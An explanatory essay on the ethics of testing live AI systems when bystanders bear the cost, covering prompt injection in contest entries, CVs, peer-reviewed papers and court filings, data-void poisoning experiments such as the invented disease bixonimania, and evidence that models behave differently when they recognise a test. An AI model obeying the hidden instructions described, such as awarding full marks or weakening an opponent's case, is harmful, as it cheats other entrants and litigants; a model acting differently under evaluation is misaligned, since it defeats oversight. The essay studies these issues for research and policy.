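# Testing Live AI Systems When Other People Bear the Cost

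## What counts as testing a live AI system, and who is a bystander?

Testing a live AI system means trying to find out how an AI product behaves while members of the public are using it or while it is making decisions about them. Companies do this to their own products. Academics, journalists, security researchers and hobbyists do it too, often without asking the company first. Many of these tests burden only the tester, but some burden people who never agreed to take part.

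The same trick can harm bystanders or leave them unaffected, depending on where it is used. Suppose a person finds wording that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules and uses it, alone at home, to get an answer the chatbot normally refuses to give. The company that runs the chatbot may object, but nobody else is worse off. The same person then enters a short-story contest in which that chatbot scores the entries, and hides similar wording in the story, telling the chatbot to award full marks. If the trick works, another writer loses the prize because of an experiment they had never heard of. The tester learns much the same thing about the chatbot in both cases.

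### The people and the terms

A live system is an AI model or product that real people are using or that is acting on them, whether or not they use it. For example, a program that screens job applications acts on applicants who never open it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, the program that turns an input into an output, from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window and is what the public mostly encounters.

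A probe, or test, is a deliberate attempt to find out how a live system behaves, and especially how it fails. A user who finds a fault by accident has not run a probe. The tester is whoever runs the probe, and the provider is the company or body that makes or runs the system. The story contest has two providers, the company that trained the chatbot and the organizer who used it as a judge, and they may feel quite differently about being tested.

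*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between a company's own evaluators, its contractors, and independent outsiders. The outsiders do not have to be specialists. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a lawyer from Melbourne was the best performer on one public testing platform when its targets were mostly chatbots.

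Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces it from military war games, in which a team played the enemy to expose a plan's weak points, to computer security, where teams stage break-ins, and then to AI. A red team in computer security has the owner's permission, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, applying it to outsiders who attack released AI systems with or without the provider's consent.

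Jailbreaking and prompt injection are two common kinds of attack. Jailbreaking, which is what the person at home was doing, means writing prompts that get around a system's safeguards. Prompt injection means placing text where an AI system will read it, in the hope that the system will treat it as an instruction.

A bystander is anyone the test can affect who is not a tester, provider or consenting participant. Medical research has a similar idea. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* uses "bystander" or "by-catch" for people who are incidentally recorded by a volunteer's sensors and do not count as research subjects.

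People who use an AI system can still be bystanders to a test of it. A customer may talk to a chatbot all day and be a bystander to someone else's test that slows it down or changes its answers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) separates people who deliberately interact with a system from those who do not, and finds that most publicly reported incidents harmed people and groups who were not interacting with the system. Those were incidents in general, not tests, and using the same division to identify bystanders to a test would leave out customers like this one.

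The provider is never a bystander under this definition, even when a test uses its money or staff time. That loss is relevant to the separate question of whether the tester needed permission.

### Permission and cost

An authorized test is one the provider has permitted by contract, published policy or invitation. A contained test affects only the tester and the system. Spillover is any burden or risk that a test places on a bystander. A test can be authorized or unauthorized, and contained or not, so there are four cases.

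| | Contained | With spillover |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | Contestants attack AI agents in a simulated environment, at the invitation of the companies that made the models | A company invites outsiders to attack its working email assistant, and the assistant sends junk to its customers' contacts |
| **Unauthorized** | A person coaxes a forbidden answer out of a chatbot on their own account, against its terms of use | A person hides an instruction to the AI judge in a contest entry |

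The top left cell describes a real contest. Kahn reports that the security company Gray Swan opened a prompt injection contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants work in sandboxes, closed environments from which an AI system should not be able to affect the outside world. Gray Swan also attacks these environments itself to see whether an agent could escape, and monitors what the agents do during the contest. These precautions contain the test, which the invitation alone would not have done.

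The bottom left cell covers testing that is prohibited but hurts nobody. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading AI companies' terms of service forbade independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended the accounts of researchers working in good faith. Much of this research consisted of typing prompts and reading the replies, and in those cases the terms were not protecting bystanders.

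The top right cell is easier to overlook because a provider's permission can seem to answer every objection, when a provider can waive only its own. Medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease are a clear parallel. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that the volunteers can consent to the infection or refuse it, while the risk of the disease spreading outside the trial falls on neighbors whom nobody has to ask. A fully approved trial can therefore still put people outside it at some risk.

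Whether a tester has permission is therefore a separate question from whether the test could harm other people. A tester with permission still has to ask who else the test might affect, and breaking a provider's rules does not by itself harm anyone.

The line between contained and spilling tests is not always sharp, because spillover includes risk as well as actual damage. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) falls close to the line. The researchers tested whether AI agents would fetch add-ons planted under misleading names. Strangers might have downloaded some of these by accident, so the researchers made sure that anyone who did received the genuine add-on's functions, and they never exposed the version carrying the attack to outsiders. This brings the expected harm close to zero, but the test is still not quite contained, because a stranger could end up with software from a source they had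 not meant to choose.

### How the cost reaches bystanders

There are at least six routes, and one test can use several of them.

- A scarce reward goes to the wrong person. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling an AI recruiter to approve it for interview; if there are only so many interviews, someone else misses out. How well this works depends on the model. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Science Report 5*, found that injected instructions raised the grades given by the older GPT-4o mini by nearly 20 percentage points on average, while recent models were much harder to sway, though Gemini 3 Pro still had a marked weakness on longer papers.

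- Shared information changes. To learn whether false web pages can mislead an AI research assistant, a tester has to put false pages where the assistant will find them, and on the open web other people will find them too. In *FORGE* (2026), which studies this attack, the researchers used offline copies of such assistants and altered no live page or search index.

- An agent acts on strangers. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a browser or an email account, with little or no human oversight. Whoever receives its message or its order spends time on it, and perhaps money, without knowing that it is part of an experiment.

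- Private data gets out. One server may handle the conversations of many customers, so a tester who tries to break through the separation between accounts succeeds by reading something that belongs to somebody else. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) the researchers avoided this by playing both attacker and victim on machines they controlled, with invented secrets to steal.

- A shared service slows down or disappears. Heavy automated testing uses capacity that other customers are waiting for, and a provider that learns of a bad flaw may switch the feature off for everyone. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so an interruption could reach people who do not know which model they depend on.

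- Somebody reuses a published method. This cost arrives after the test is over, and even a perfectly contained test can produce it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, releases working attack texts with a warning attached, because developers need real specimens to test against. In *FORGE* the researchers made the opposite choice and withheld their attack documents and the tools for building them.

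### Why test a live system at all?

Outsiders often cannot test a copy of a live system instead, because many providers keep their models private and let the public reach them only through an account. Other providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own machine. But that copy lacks the filters, tools and standing instructions that the provider adds to the live product. For this reason, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's own testing, describes red teaming as an attack on the whole product.

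Providers do have copies and can build sandboxes around them, but a sandbox can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of whether AI agents keep within their instructions, describes two such faults. When an agent misspelled a field name, the simulated database ignored the filter and returned everything, and the agent carried on as though the filter had worked. The other fault limited broad searches to the fifty records that best fitted the rules, so an agent could not have strayed out of bounds whatever it was trying to do. The researchers found this second fault by checking whether the sandbox was protecting the agent, not through a failing test. They threw out 51 runs in all.

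Simulators that work as intended can miss failures too. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated smart homes with physical ones. All 240 trials involving lights passed in the simulator, but a camera pointed at the real lights recorded 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. This is good evidence for testing with real equipment but weaker evidence for testing around strangers, since real lamps can be tested with no bystanders present.

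A more awkward problem is that AI models can behave differently when a situation looks like a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they had recognized a test, and found them in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, in 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had opted in.

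Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap as ED = P_T − P_D, where P_T is the rate of some behavior under test-like conditions and P_D is its rate under conditions like ordinary use. In their worked example, a model behaves deceptively in 5% of test runs, and its maker says the rate in real use will be at most 10%. If the test setting suppresses the behavior by 20 percentage points, then ED is −0.20 and the real rate is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. The 20 points are hypothetical, but any suppression of more than 5 points would put the real rate above 10%. Averaging over more runs doesn't help, because a model that misbehaves in every test and never in use gets the same blended score as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

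People also use AI systems in such varied ways that a test team is unlikely to anticipate them all. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which medical models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also cite work showing that a harmful request can get past a model's safety training if the user puts it in the past tense.

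Live tests also have drawbacks. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison between models needs matched conditions, which are hard to arrange in a live setting, and treats controlled and live tests as complements. Outsiders can also see very little of how a closed product works. Longpre and colleagues observe that when a request fails, it can be hard to tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined it or the interface cut off the reply.

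How much a tester needs a live system therefore depends on the claim being tested. A contained test can show that a system can fail in a certain way, at least under the conditions of the test. It is poor evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use, for which live conditions give better evidence. The writer in the story contest could have pasted the story into the chatbot at home, asked for a mark, and learned whether hidden words can sway it. Only the contest would show whether the trick also gets past the organizer's settings and any human who checks the results, but testing it there would put another entrant at a disadvantage.

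## What if the AI is choosing between people?

When an AI system ranks people for a limited number of rewards, a tester who moves up the ranking moves somebody else down. Adding numbers to the story contest shows how much harm this can do.

### A contest with ten prizes

Suppose 100 writers enter a contest in which an AI judge scores their stories and the ten highest scorers win $1,000 each. On merit, the tester's story would come 40th, but the tester has planted an instruction in it that has a 30% chance of lifting it into the top ten. If that happens, the writer who should have come tenth comes eleventh and wins nothing. That writer's expected loss is 0.30 × $1,000, or $300.

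The tester's expected winnings are also $300, even if the tester only wanted to learn something. The whole loss falls on the tenth-place writer, a stranger who will probably never hear about the test. The nine writers ranked higher still get their prizes, and those ranked 11th to 39th drop a place but weren't going to win anything. It is harder to say whether losing a prize that nobody owed them wrongs the tenth-place writer, but that writer agreed to compete against other stories, not hidden instructions.

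Suppose the organizer has a 50% chance of finding the instruction before the prizes go out, whether or not it worked. The organizer would then stop trusting the AI's scores and hire people to read every story again, which would cost $1,000 at 20 minutes a story and $30 an hour. The tenth-placed writer's expected loss halves to $150, but the second judging adds an expected cost of 0.50 × $1,000, or $500, so the total rises from $300 to $650. The organizer pays most of that, but a second judging would also make the other 99 entrants wait longer for a result. Human readers might also prefer a different ten stories, in which case someone whom the AI had fairly placed in the top ten would still lose $1,000.

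The organizer could avoid most of this by throwing out the tester's entry and leaving the other scores alone. But finding one hidden instruction gives the organizer reason to wonder about the other 99 stories. If five writers ranked below tenth each plant an instruction, and each independently has the same 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The tenth-placed writer's expected loss is then about $830. Writers in ninth place and above can lose prizes too, and the total expected loss reaches 5 × $300, or $1,500.

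Small changes to the design remove most of the loss:

| Design | Expected loss to the tenth-placed writer | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry, competing for a prize | $300 | Whether the trick worked once, under real conditions |
| Entry outside the prize pool, by agreement with the organizer | $0 | The same |
| Withdrawal after scoring but before ranking, with a 10% chance that the withdrawal fails | 0.10 × 0.30 × $1,000 = $30 | The same, if the tester gets to see the score |
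| Test on a copy of the judge | $0 | How often the trick works on the model, without the organizer's settings and checks |

The zeros hold only under certain conditions. An entry outside the prize pool is harmless if the AI scores each story separately, but if it compares stories with one another, that entry may still affect who wins. With the organizer's agreement, the contest also doesn't need to be judged again, because the organizer knows from the start which entry to set aside. Many contests announce only the final ranking, so a tester who withdraws before then learns nothing. If the contest accepts only 100 entries, the tester has also taken a place that another writer could have used.

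Testing on a copy is less harmful than a live test and better at showing whether the model is vulnerable at all. One live entry gives the tester a single attempt, which fails 70% of the time, and after a failure the tester cannot tell whether the judge is robust or the attempt was unlucky. Ten attempts on a copy take nothing from anybody and have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.97.

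A tester who insists on using the real contest can also have the instruction ask for the lowest mark instead of the highest. This tests much the same weakness, and if it works, the story falls from 40th to 100th and nobody loses a prize. A model might resist one instruction more than the other, and the organizer may still have to judge everything again. Even so, a tester who asks for the highest mark has to explain that choice.

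### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Before accepting a paper, a journal or conference sends it to other researchers for review, and some reviewers paste it into a chatbot. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, recounts that in July 2025, 18 manuscripts were found to contain hidden prompts on a preprint site, where researchers post papers that journals have not yet published. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes a press report from the same month that describes such prompts. Some only requested a positive review or told the AI to leave out any weaknesses, and one supplied specific praise for the AI to use.

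Schneier calls this an obvious extension of hiding instructions in résumés. He traces the idea to early 2023, when a researcher got Microsoft's Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel. That prank took nothing from a rival, because nobody else was competing for the description. But a favorable review can hurt other papers' chances, because conferences reject most submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions in 2026. Unlike an undeserved win in a contest with ten prizes, an undeserved acceptance does not displace one identifiable entrant. The loss probably falls among borderline papers, whose authors are even less likely to notice it than the writer in tenth place.

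Authors who hid prompts in their papers said they were testing reviewers. Many conferences and journals forbid reviewers to use AI, so a hidden prompt could affect only a reviewer who was already breaking the rules. *llm usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, includes an interview with an author who had hidden a prompt. The interviewer asked whether the author had considered a prompt that brought no advantage, such as one telling the AI to refuse the review or write a risotto recipe. The author had not, but said that in hindsight it would have been the better choice because it might not have risked rejection. The author also worried that a reviewer who saw a recipe would notice the trap and avoid it.

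That worry is reasonable, and a prompt that produces praise does avoid alerting the reviewer. But it barely tests anything, because human reviewers who like a paper also write favorable reviews. A favorable review is therefore almost no evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it. And an author who did suspect AI would have to give up a good review to report it. A useful detector needs a result that an honest reviewer would be very unlikely to produce by chance and that the cheating reviewer will not notice. The interviewer pointed out that such methods exist and called them perhaps the most ethical defense against AI-written reviews.

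ICML made the same distinction in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* in July 2025. It called a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if the author meant to obtain a favorable review, and acceptable if the author meant to detect AI use. It also rejected the argument that such prompts affect only reviewers who break the rules, since offering a reviewer a bribe is misconduct even though the reviewer is forbidden to take it.

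ICML's response was less strict than its definition. It learned of the problem after it had decided which papers to accept, and then found hidden prompts in a handful of the accepted papers. It kept those papers because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but it reported the authors to its oversight committee and board. Keeping the papers may have been humane, but anyone who had missed out on a place because of them still didn't get one.

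Publishers have since gone further. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a biomechanics paper whose preprint contained a hidden instruction to write a balanced but ultimately good review. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in published work, found it while searching for such prompts out of curiosity. The publisher retracted the paper even though the journal version no longer contained the hidden text. The wording also counts against any claim that this was a test. A conscientious human might write a balanced review that ends well, so anyone hoping to catch an AI would have asked for something that stood out more.

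### When the organizers hide the prompts

In 2026 ICML itself put hidden prompts into every submitted paper. It had two rules for reviewers, one banning AI altogether and the other allowing it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Reviewers under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either rule. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the organizers, explains how they checked whether reviewers kept to the ban. They drew up a list of 170,000 phrases and chose two at random for each paper. A hidden prompt told any AI reading the paper to include both phrases in its review.

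This avoids the main problem with the authors' prompts, because the phrases express no opinion of the paper and an AI that follows the instruction does not favor one author over another by doing so. The list yields about 14 billion possible pairs, so a human reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right two by accident. The organizers also ran a contained test first, trying the prompts on leading AI models shortly before the submission deadline. Most of the models followed them more than 80% of the time.

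The prompts exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues later put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, so the objection to the method is not that it falsely accused reviewers. ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

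Those rejected papers are where people who had done nothing could lose out. ICML requires each paper to nominate one of its authors as a reciprocal reviewer, someone who reviews other people's papers in return for having their own considered. If that author broke the AI ban, ICML rejected the paper, whoever else had written it. The 497 papers belonged to 398 reviewers. (ICML's first announcement attributed them to all 506, but a correction eight days later explained that the other 108 were not the nominated reviewer for any paper still under consideration.)

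Agarwal and colleagues do not give the number of co-authors, but the conference's totals allow a rough estimate. Kim and colleagues count 76,159 authors for the 24,661 submissions. That means an average of at least three names per paper, since they count someone with several papers only once. If the rejected papers were typical, they had about 1,500 names on them in all, or about 1,000 after removing one per paper for the offending reviewer. Fewer than 1,000 people may have been innocent, because one person could appear on several of the papers and some co-authors may have known what the reviewer was doing or broken the rule themselves. Still, it is hard to believe that all of them were at fault.

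Those co-authors had accepted the risk to some extent. ICML announced in advance that every paper had to have a nominated reviewer, and its *Peer-review Ethics* warned that a reviewer's misconduct could lead to the rejection of every paper that person had submitted. The organizers rejected only the papers for which the offender was the nominated reviewer. A shared penalty also gives co-authors a reason to nominate someone reliable. But reviews are confidential, so the co-authors could not have read the offending one before it was submitted.

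The penalty was also uneven, because the 108 reviewers with no paper depending on them broke the same rule and lost nothing comparable. ICML could have punished only the reviewers who broke the rule, by barring them from reviewing or from submitting the following year. Perhaps that would have deterred fewer people, but we can't tell from the evidence ICML has published, which comes from one penalty at one conference.

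The organizers can point to bystanders whose interests favored the test. For 29.4% of papers in the main part of the conference, authors had asked for reviewers who used no AI, and ICML could not have kept its promise to them without some means of checking. Nihar Shah, who led the work, said in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of careless AI-written reviews. Shah was defending his own project, but the complaint is common.

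Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts mainly catch the most careless reviewers, who upload the paper and copy out the answer. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. This share of survey respondents is not directly comparable with 1% of all reviews, but it suggests that most offenders were not caught. Kim and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment on the two rules and found similar acceptance rates, 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the more permissive rule. But both rules forbade reviewers to hand their judgment to an AI, and reviewers broke both, so the experiment cannot show what careless AI-written reviews do to a paper's chances. It therefore does not establish that ICML rejected 497 papers to enforce a ban that made no difference.

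NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also used hidden prompts in its 2026 reviewing. It planned to let each reviewer use a supplied AI tool on some papers and no AI on the rest (*Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS, 2026). The Transmitter reports that several reviewers objected when they found the prompts. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on." Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing, called it a poor mechanism that does little about the deeper problems of peer review.

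Auer also described a more concrete harm. He first rejected one of his assigned papers because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, and changed his mind only when he found prompts in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing them online. His suspicion was natural because NeurIPS strictly prohibits authors from using prompt injection. In effect, the organizers had planted evidence of misconduct in innocent authors' papers. The committee told reviewers who wrote in about the prompts not to penalize the paper, but that could not help an author whose reviewer noticed the prompt and didn't write in. Auer thinks this may have hurt more papers.

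The obvious remedy is to tell reviewers in advance that every paper carries a prompt, which would protect authors from being blamed for what the organizers did. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective, and no doubt it would. But an announcement evidently does not ruin the method. Word of ICML's prompts was public for almost the whole of its review period, and they still exposed 795 reviews, though ICML might have caught more in secret.

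Authors now have less room to run such tests. In 2025, ICML accepted prompts meant to detect AI use. Its 2026 rules forbid authors to insert any text intended to manipulate an AI. The rules list favorable reviews as only one example of such manipulation and make no exception for detection. The penalty can extend to all of an author's papers, whether or not the co-authors knew.

### Hidden instructions to a court

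A lawsuit usually has one opponent, so it is easier to identify who loses than when a paper competes with thousands of others. In July 2026 someone suing without a lawyer in Connecticut filed a document containing hidden instructions for any AI that might read it. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that the plaintiff had accused the New York Bariatric Group of privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the court's account of the instructions' purpose. The plaintiff had asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to respond as the rules require, and the chief clerk had refused. The hidden text directed an AI to agree with the filing and work toward reversing the refusal.

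The hidden text could not have worked, because the court did not use AI to process documents, and a person there noticed something odd about the page's layout. But if the court had used an AI that obeyed the text, the defendant could have moved closer to losing without a decision on the merits, because of a message its lawyers had never seen and could not answer. Judge Walter Spader Jr. focused his 14-page sanctions decision on this problem. He reasoned that a filing is addressed to the opponent as well as the court, so whatever a party says to influence the outcome has to be said where the other side can hear it. He compared the hidden text to sending an automated agent to talk secretly to a juror.

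The plaintiff said this had been an audit of the court's systems. In an email to Koebler, the plaintiff wrote that if the court had no AI, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if it did have one, the instruction would reveal it and the audit would have succeeded.

People have a strong interest in knowing whether an AI is helping to decide their cases, and an outsider may struggle to find out. But the outcome that matters most to the defendant is the one in which the AI follows the instruction and nobody realizes. The audit would then count as a success even though it had hurt the defendant's case. The plaintiff might not have learned anything either, because a court can grant a motion on its merits, just as a reviewer can sincerely like a paper. A harmless instruction, such as one to include an unusual word, would have been a better test and would not have put the defendant at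 a disadvantage. The plaintiff could also have asked the court whether it used AI.

The explanation was less credible because it came after the court had found the text. According to Techdirt, the plaintiff also hid jokes in later filings, including the reply to the order to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. A filer who wanted a judge to believe the text was part of an audit would do better to write down the plan beforehand and leave it with someone who had no stake in the case. That could make the claim of good faith credible and might reasonably earn a lighter sanction. It would not excuse using an instruction to seek a ruling, because the opponent faces the same risk whatever the filer's motive.

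Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that a labor court in Brazil fined two lawyers $16,000 over a similar attempt. The court's AI tool flagged hidden text that told an AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. The judge treated this as an attempt to manipulate the court's tool. But the other side normally contests a petition and challenges its documents, so the instruction would suit an AI working for the opposing lawyers at least as well. If that AI was the intended reader, the opponent would have been both the target and the victim, paying for a defense that its adversary had secretly weakened.

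Lawyers can study this problem without involving an opponent. Techdirt notes that some lawyers tried hidden instructions on various AI models themselves and found that some models pointed out the trick at once while others did not. That is roughly what a court would need to know before buying a tool that summarizes filings. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, also warned about the danger without relying on a live lawsuit, a year before the Connecticut case.

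### When attacking the AI is the game

Gray Swan also gives out scarce rewards on the Arena, the platform where it runs its attack contest. Kahn reports that, besides prize money, the best contestants may get invitations to work on real testing jobs. So one contestant's successful attack can cost another a good deal of money, just as in the story contest. But everyone entered the Arena contest knowing that contestants win by fooling the AI, so they accepted that they might lose to a better attack.

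The contestants' agreement covers only attacks on the target AI models. A contestant who tampered with the scoring would be cheating the others, much like the writer with the hidden instruction. Gray Swan's rules also hold contestants responsible for the tools they bring. A human has to direct each AI agent, and the company bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't. On the public platform, contestants test only models that still have their safeguards. Gray Swan reserves some tests of models without safeguards for private contests with vetted participants who have signed confidentiality agreements.

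Some rankings have no such agreement behind them, but researchers have still found ways to test them without changing anybody's place. For example, a public leaderboard may rank AI models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two answers. A high position is valuable to the company that made the model, and a false vote that raises one model can lower another. To study how easily someone could rig such a ranking, researchers have run simulations that add false votes to records of past voting and recalculate the positions. These simulations don't change the live ranking that other people rely on.

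A copy works unusually well here because the ranking is calculated from votes. Anyone with the voting records and the formula can reproduce it closely, which is rarely true of an AI judge with private settings. But the simulation doesn't show whether the people running the leaderboard would notice the false votes and discard them. To test that on the live site, researchers could ask the operator to let them cast marked votes and to remove those votes before updating the ranking, much as a contest organizer could score a story without considering it for a prize.

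## What if the test changes the answers other users get?

A false web page can affect anyone who later asks an AI system about its subject, whereas a hidden instruction in a contest entry affects the people in that contest. The tester cannot know who will ask. In 2024 a Swedish research team posted false information online about an eye disease it had invented, and in 2026 a BBC journalist posted a false claim that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Both later told the public what they had done.

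### How a false page gets into an answer

Many chatbots turn a user's question into a web search, and the model writes an answer from the text of some of the matching pages. A false page has the most influence when nobody else has written about its subject, because no other page contradicts it. Researchers call such a gap a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an invented claim, linked to the real Singapore Airshow, that small aircraft are always red. Someone could start the rumor at the show or on social media, and people who then asked a chatbot about it might get an answer based on a page planted to support the claim.

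A page can also reach users through training. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has been copying web pages since 2007, and AI developers filter its archive and train models on what is left. Each passage slightly adjusts a model's weights, but the trained model contains no separate copy of the page that anyone could find and delete.

If the tester takes the page down, new searches will stop finding it once the search engine has updated its index and stored copies. But the archive still holds its copy, and any model that learned the claim in training still has it. Once the developer hears about the falsehood, they can leave the page out of the next training run or train the model further to reject the claim, but they can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded. One page among billions may have no effect on the model at all. A false page is less likely to change answers through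 training than through search, but when it does, the change is much harder to reverse.

### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students how language models get their information. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a clear example of a loose mention of a condition growing into a full-blown disease. In March 2024 her team posted twice on the blogging site Medium about "bixonimania", a made-up condition that supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens.

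Two preprints followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) went online on April 26. Its abstract gave an estimated prevalence of one person in 90,000 and described a program that detected the disease with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), posted on May 6, described a randomized trial in which 50 people sat under blue light for up to 12 hours a day. After four weeks, their eyelid pigmentation had supposedly risen by 15%.

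The team planted plenty of clues. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The May preprint describes its participants as "made-up" and acknowledges funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. A dermatologist would also have noticed that the ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry, and that the preprint includes skin types Q and Z, although the standard scale runs from I to VI.

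But the May preprint also reassures readers by claiming approval from an ethics board and informed consent from the participants. Three of its references cannot be real, because they have bixonimania in their titles, yet they are attributed to real dermatology journals. Anyone who read the whole May preprint should still have realized it was fake, but the April preprint's abstract contains no obvious joke, so someone who read only that abstract might not have.

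Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as "nondamaging as possible". The physicians and patients could help the team choose a mild disease and plant good clues, but they could not consent on behalf of the people who would later ask a chatbot about their eyes.

The chatbots were soon repeating the claim. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms fitted. La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026) adds that Perplexity, an AI search service, gave the figure of one in 90,000. That number is good evidence that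 the answer drew on the team's made-up material, because a model could produce the link to blue light from a leading question but would be unlikely to produce the team's invented statistic by chance.

Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, and others from asking about discolored eyelids and blue light. The difference matters for bystanders because someone who has never heard of the disease wouldn't type its name but might describe its symptoms. In Osmanovic Thunström's own trials, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

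The dates also suggest that the early answers came from search. Copilot and Gemini were repeating the claim within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers rarely collect a page, train a model on it and release the model that quickly. The best-known results are therefore probably weak evidence about training data, which was a large part of what Osmanovic Thunström wanted to explain. Some later answers may have come from training, but the experiment could not separate the two.

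The disease then appeared in a real medical paper. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in its discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. According to Osmanovic Thunström, this made matters worse, because chatbots could now draw on a peer-reviewed journal that named the disease.

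The journal, Cureus, published that paper in November 2024 and retracted it on March 30, 2026, after a query from Nature. Nature published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment on April 7. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the May preprint, *Bixonimania*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the April preprint.

### The hot-dog ranking

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain recalled getting a tip that people all over the internet were changing what AI tools told others simply by publishing articles on their own websites. In February 2026 he tried it on his personal site, which gets little traffic. His article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and ranked the best of them, with himself first, by the results of a South Dakota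 contest he had invented.

The other names included real reporters who had agreed to appear, such as Drew Harwell of the Washington Post. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Some answers included a warning that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire. He reported that the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while afterwards.

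That line made the test harder for the chatbots, since it showed that a false page could get them to accept claims they might otherwise question just by denying that it was a joke. It also gave human readers a false assurance, whereas Osmanovic Thunström had given her readers clues. The subject was so silly that believing the page would probably not have hurt anyone.

The answers Germain got within a day must have come from search, because no developer retrains a chatbot overnight. The episode is still sometimes described as an attack on training data, as in the title of Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Search also helped the correction spread. On February 25 a reader of the blog posted an answer from Grok, another chatbot, which still called Germain the "reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion" but also described his article as deliberately fake.

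### Comparing the two

| | Bixonimania | Hot-dog ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of the falsehood | A false explanation for real symptoms | A false belief about who eats the most hot dogs |
| Who might act on it | People with sore or discolored eyelids; researchers writing about them | Almost nobody |
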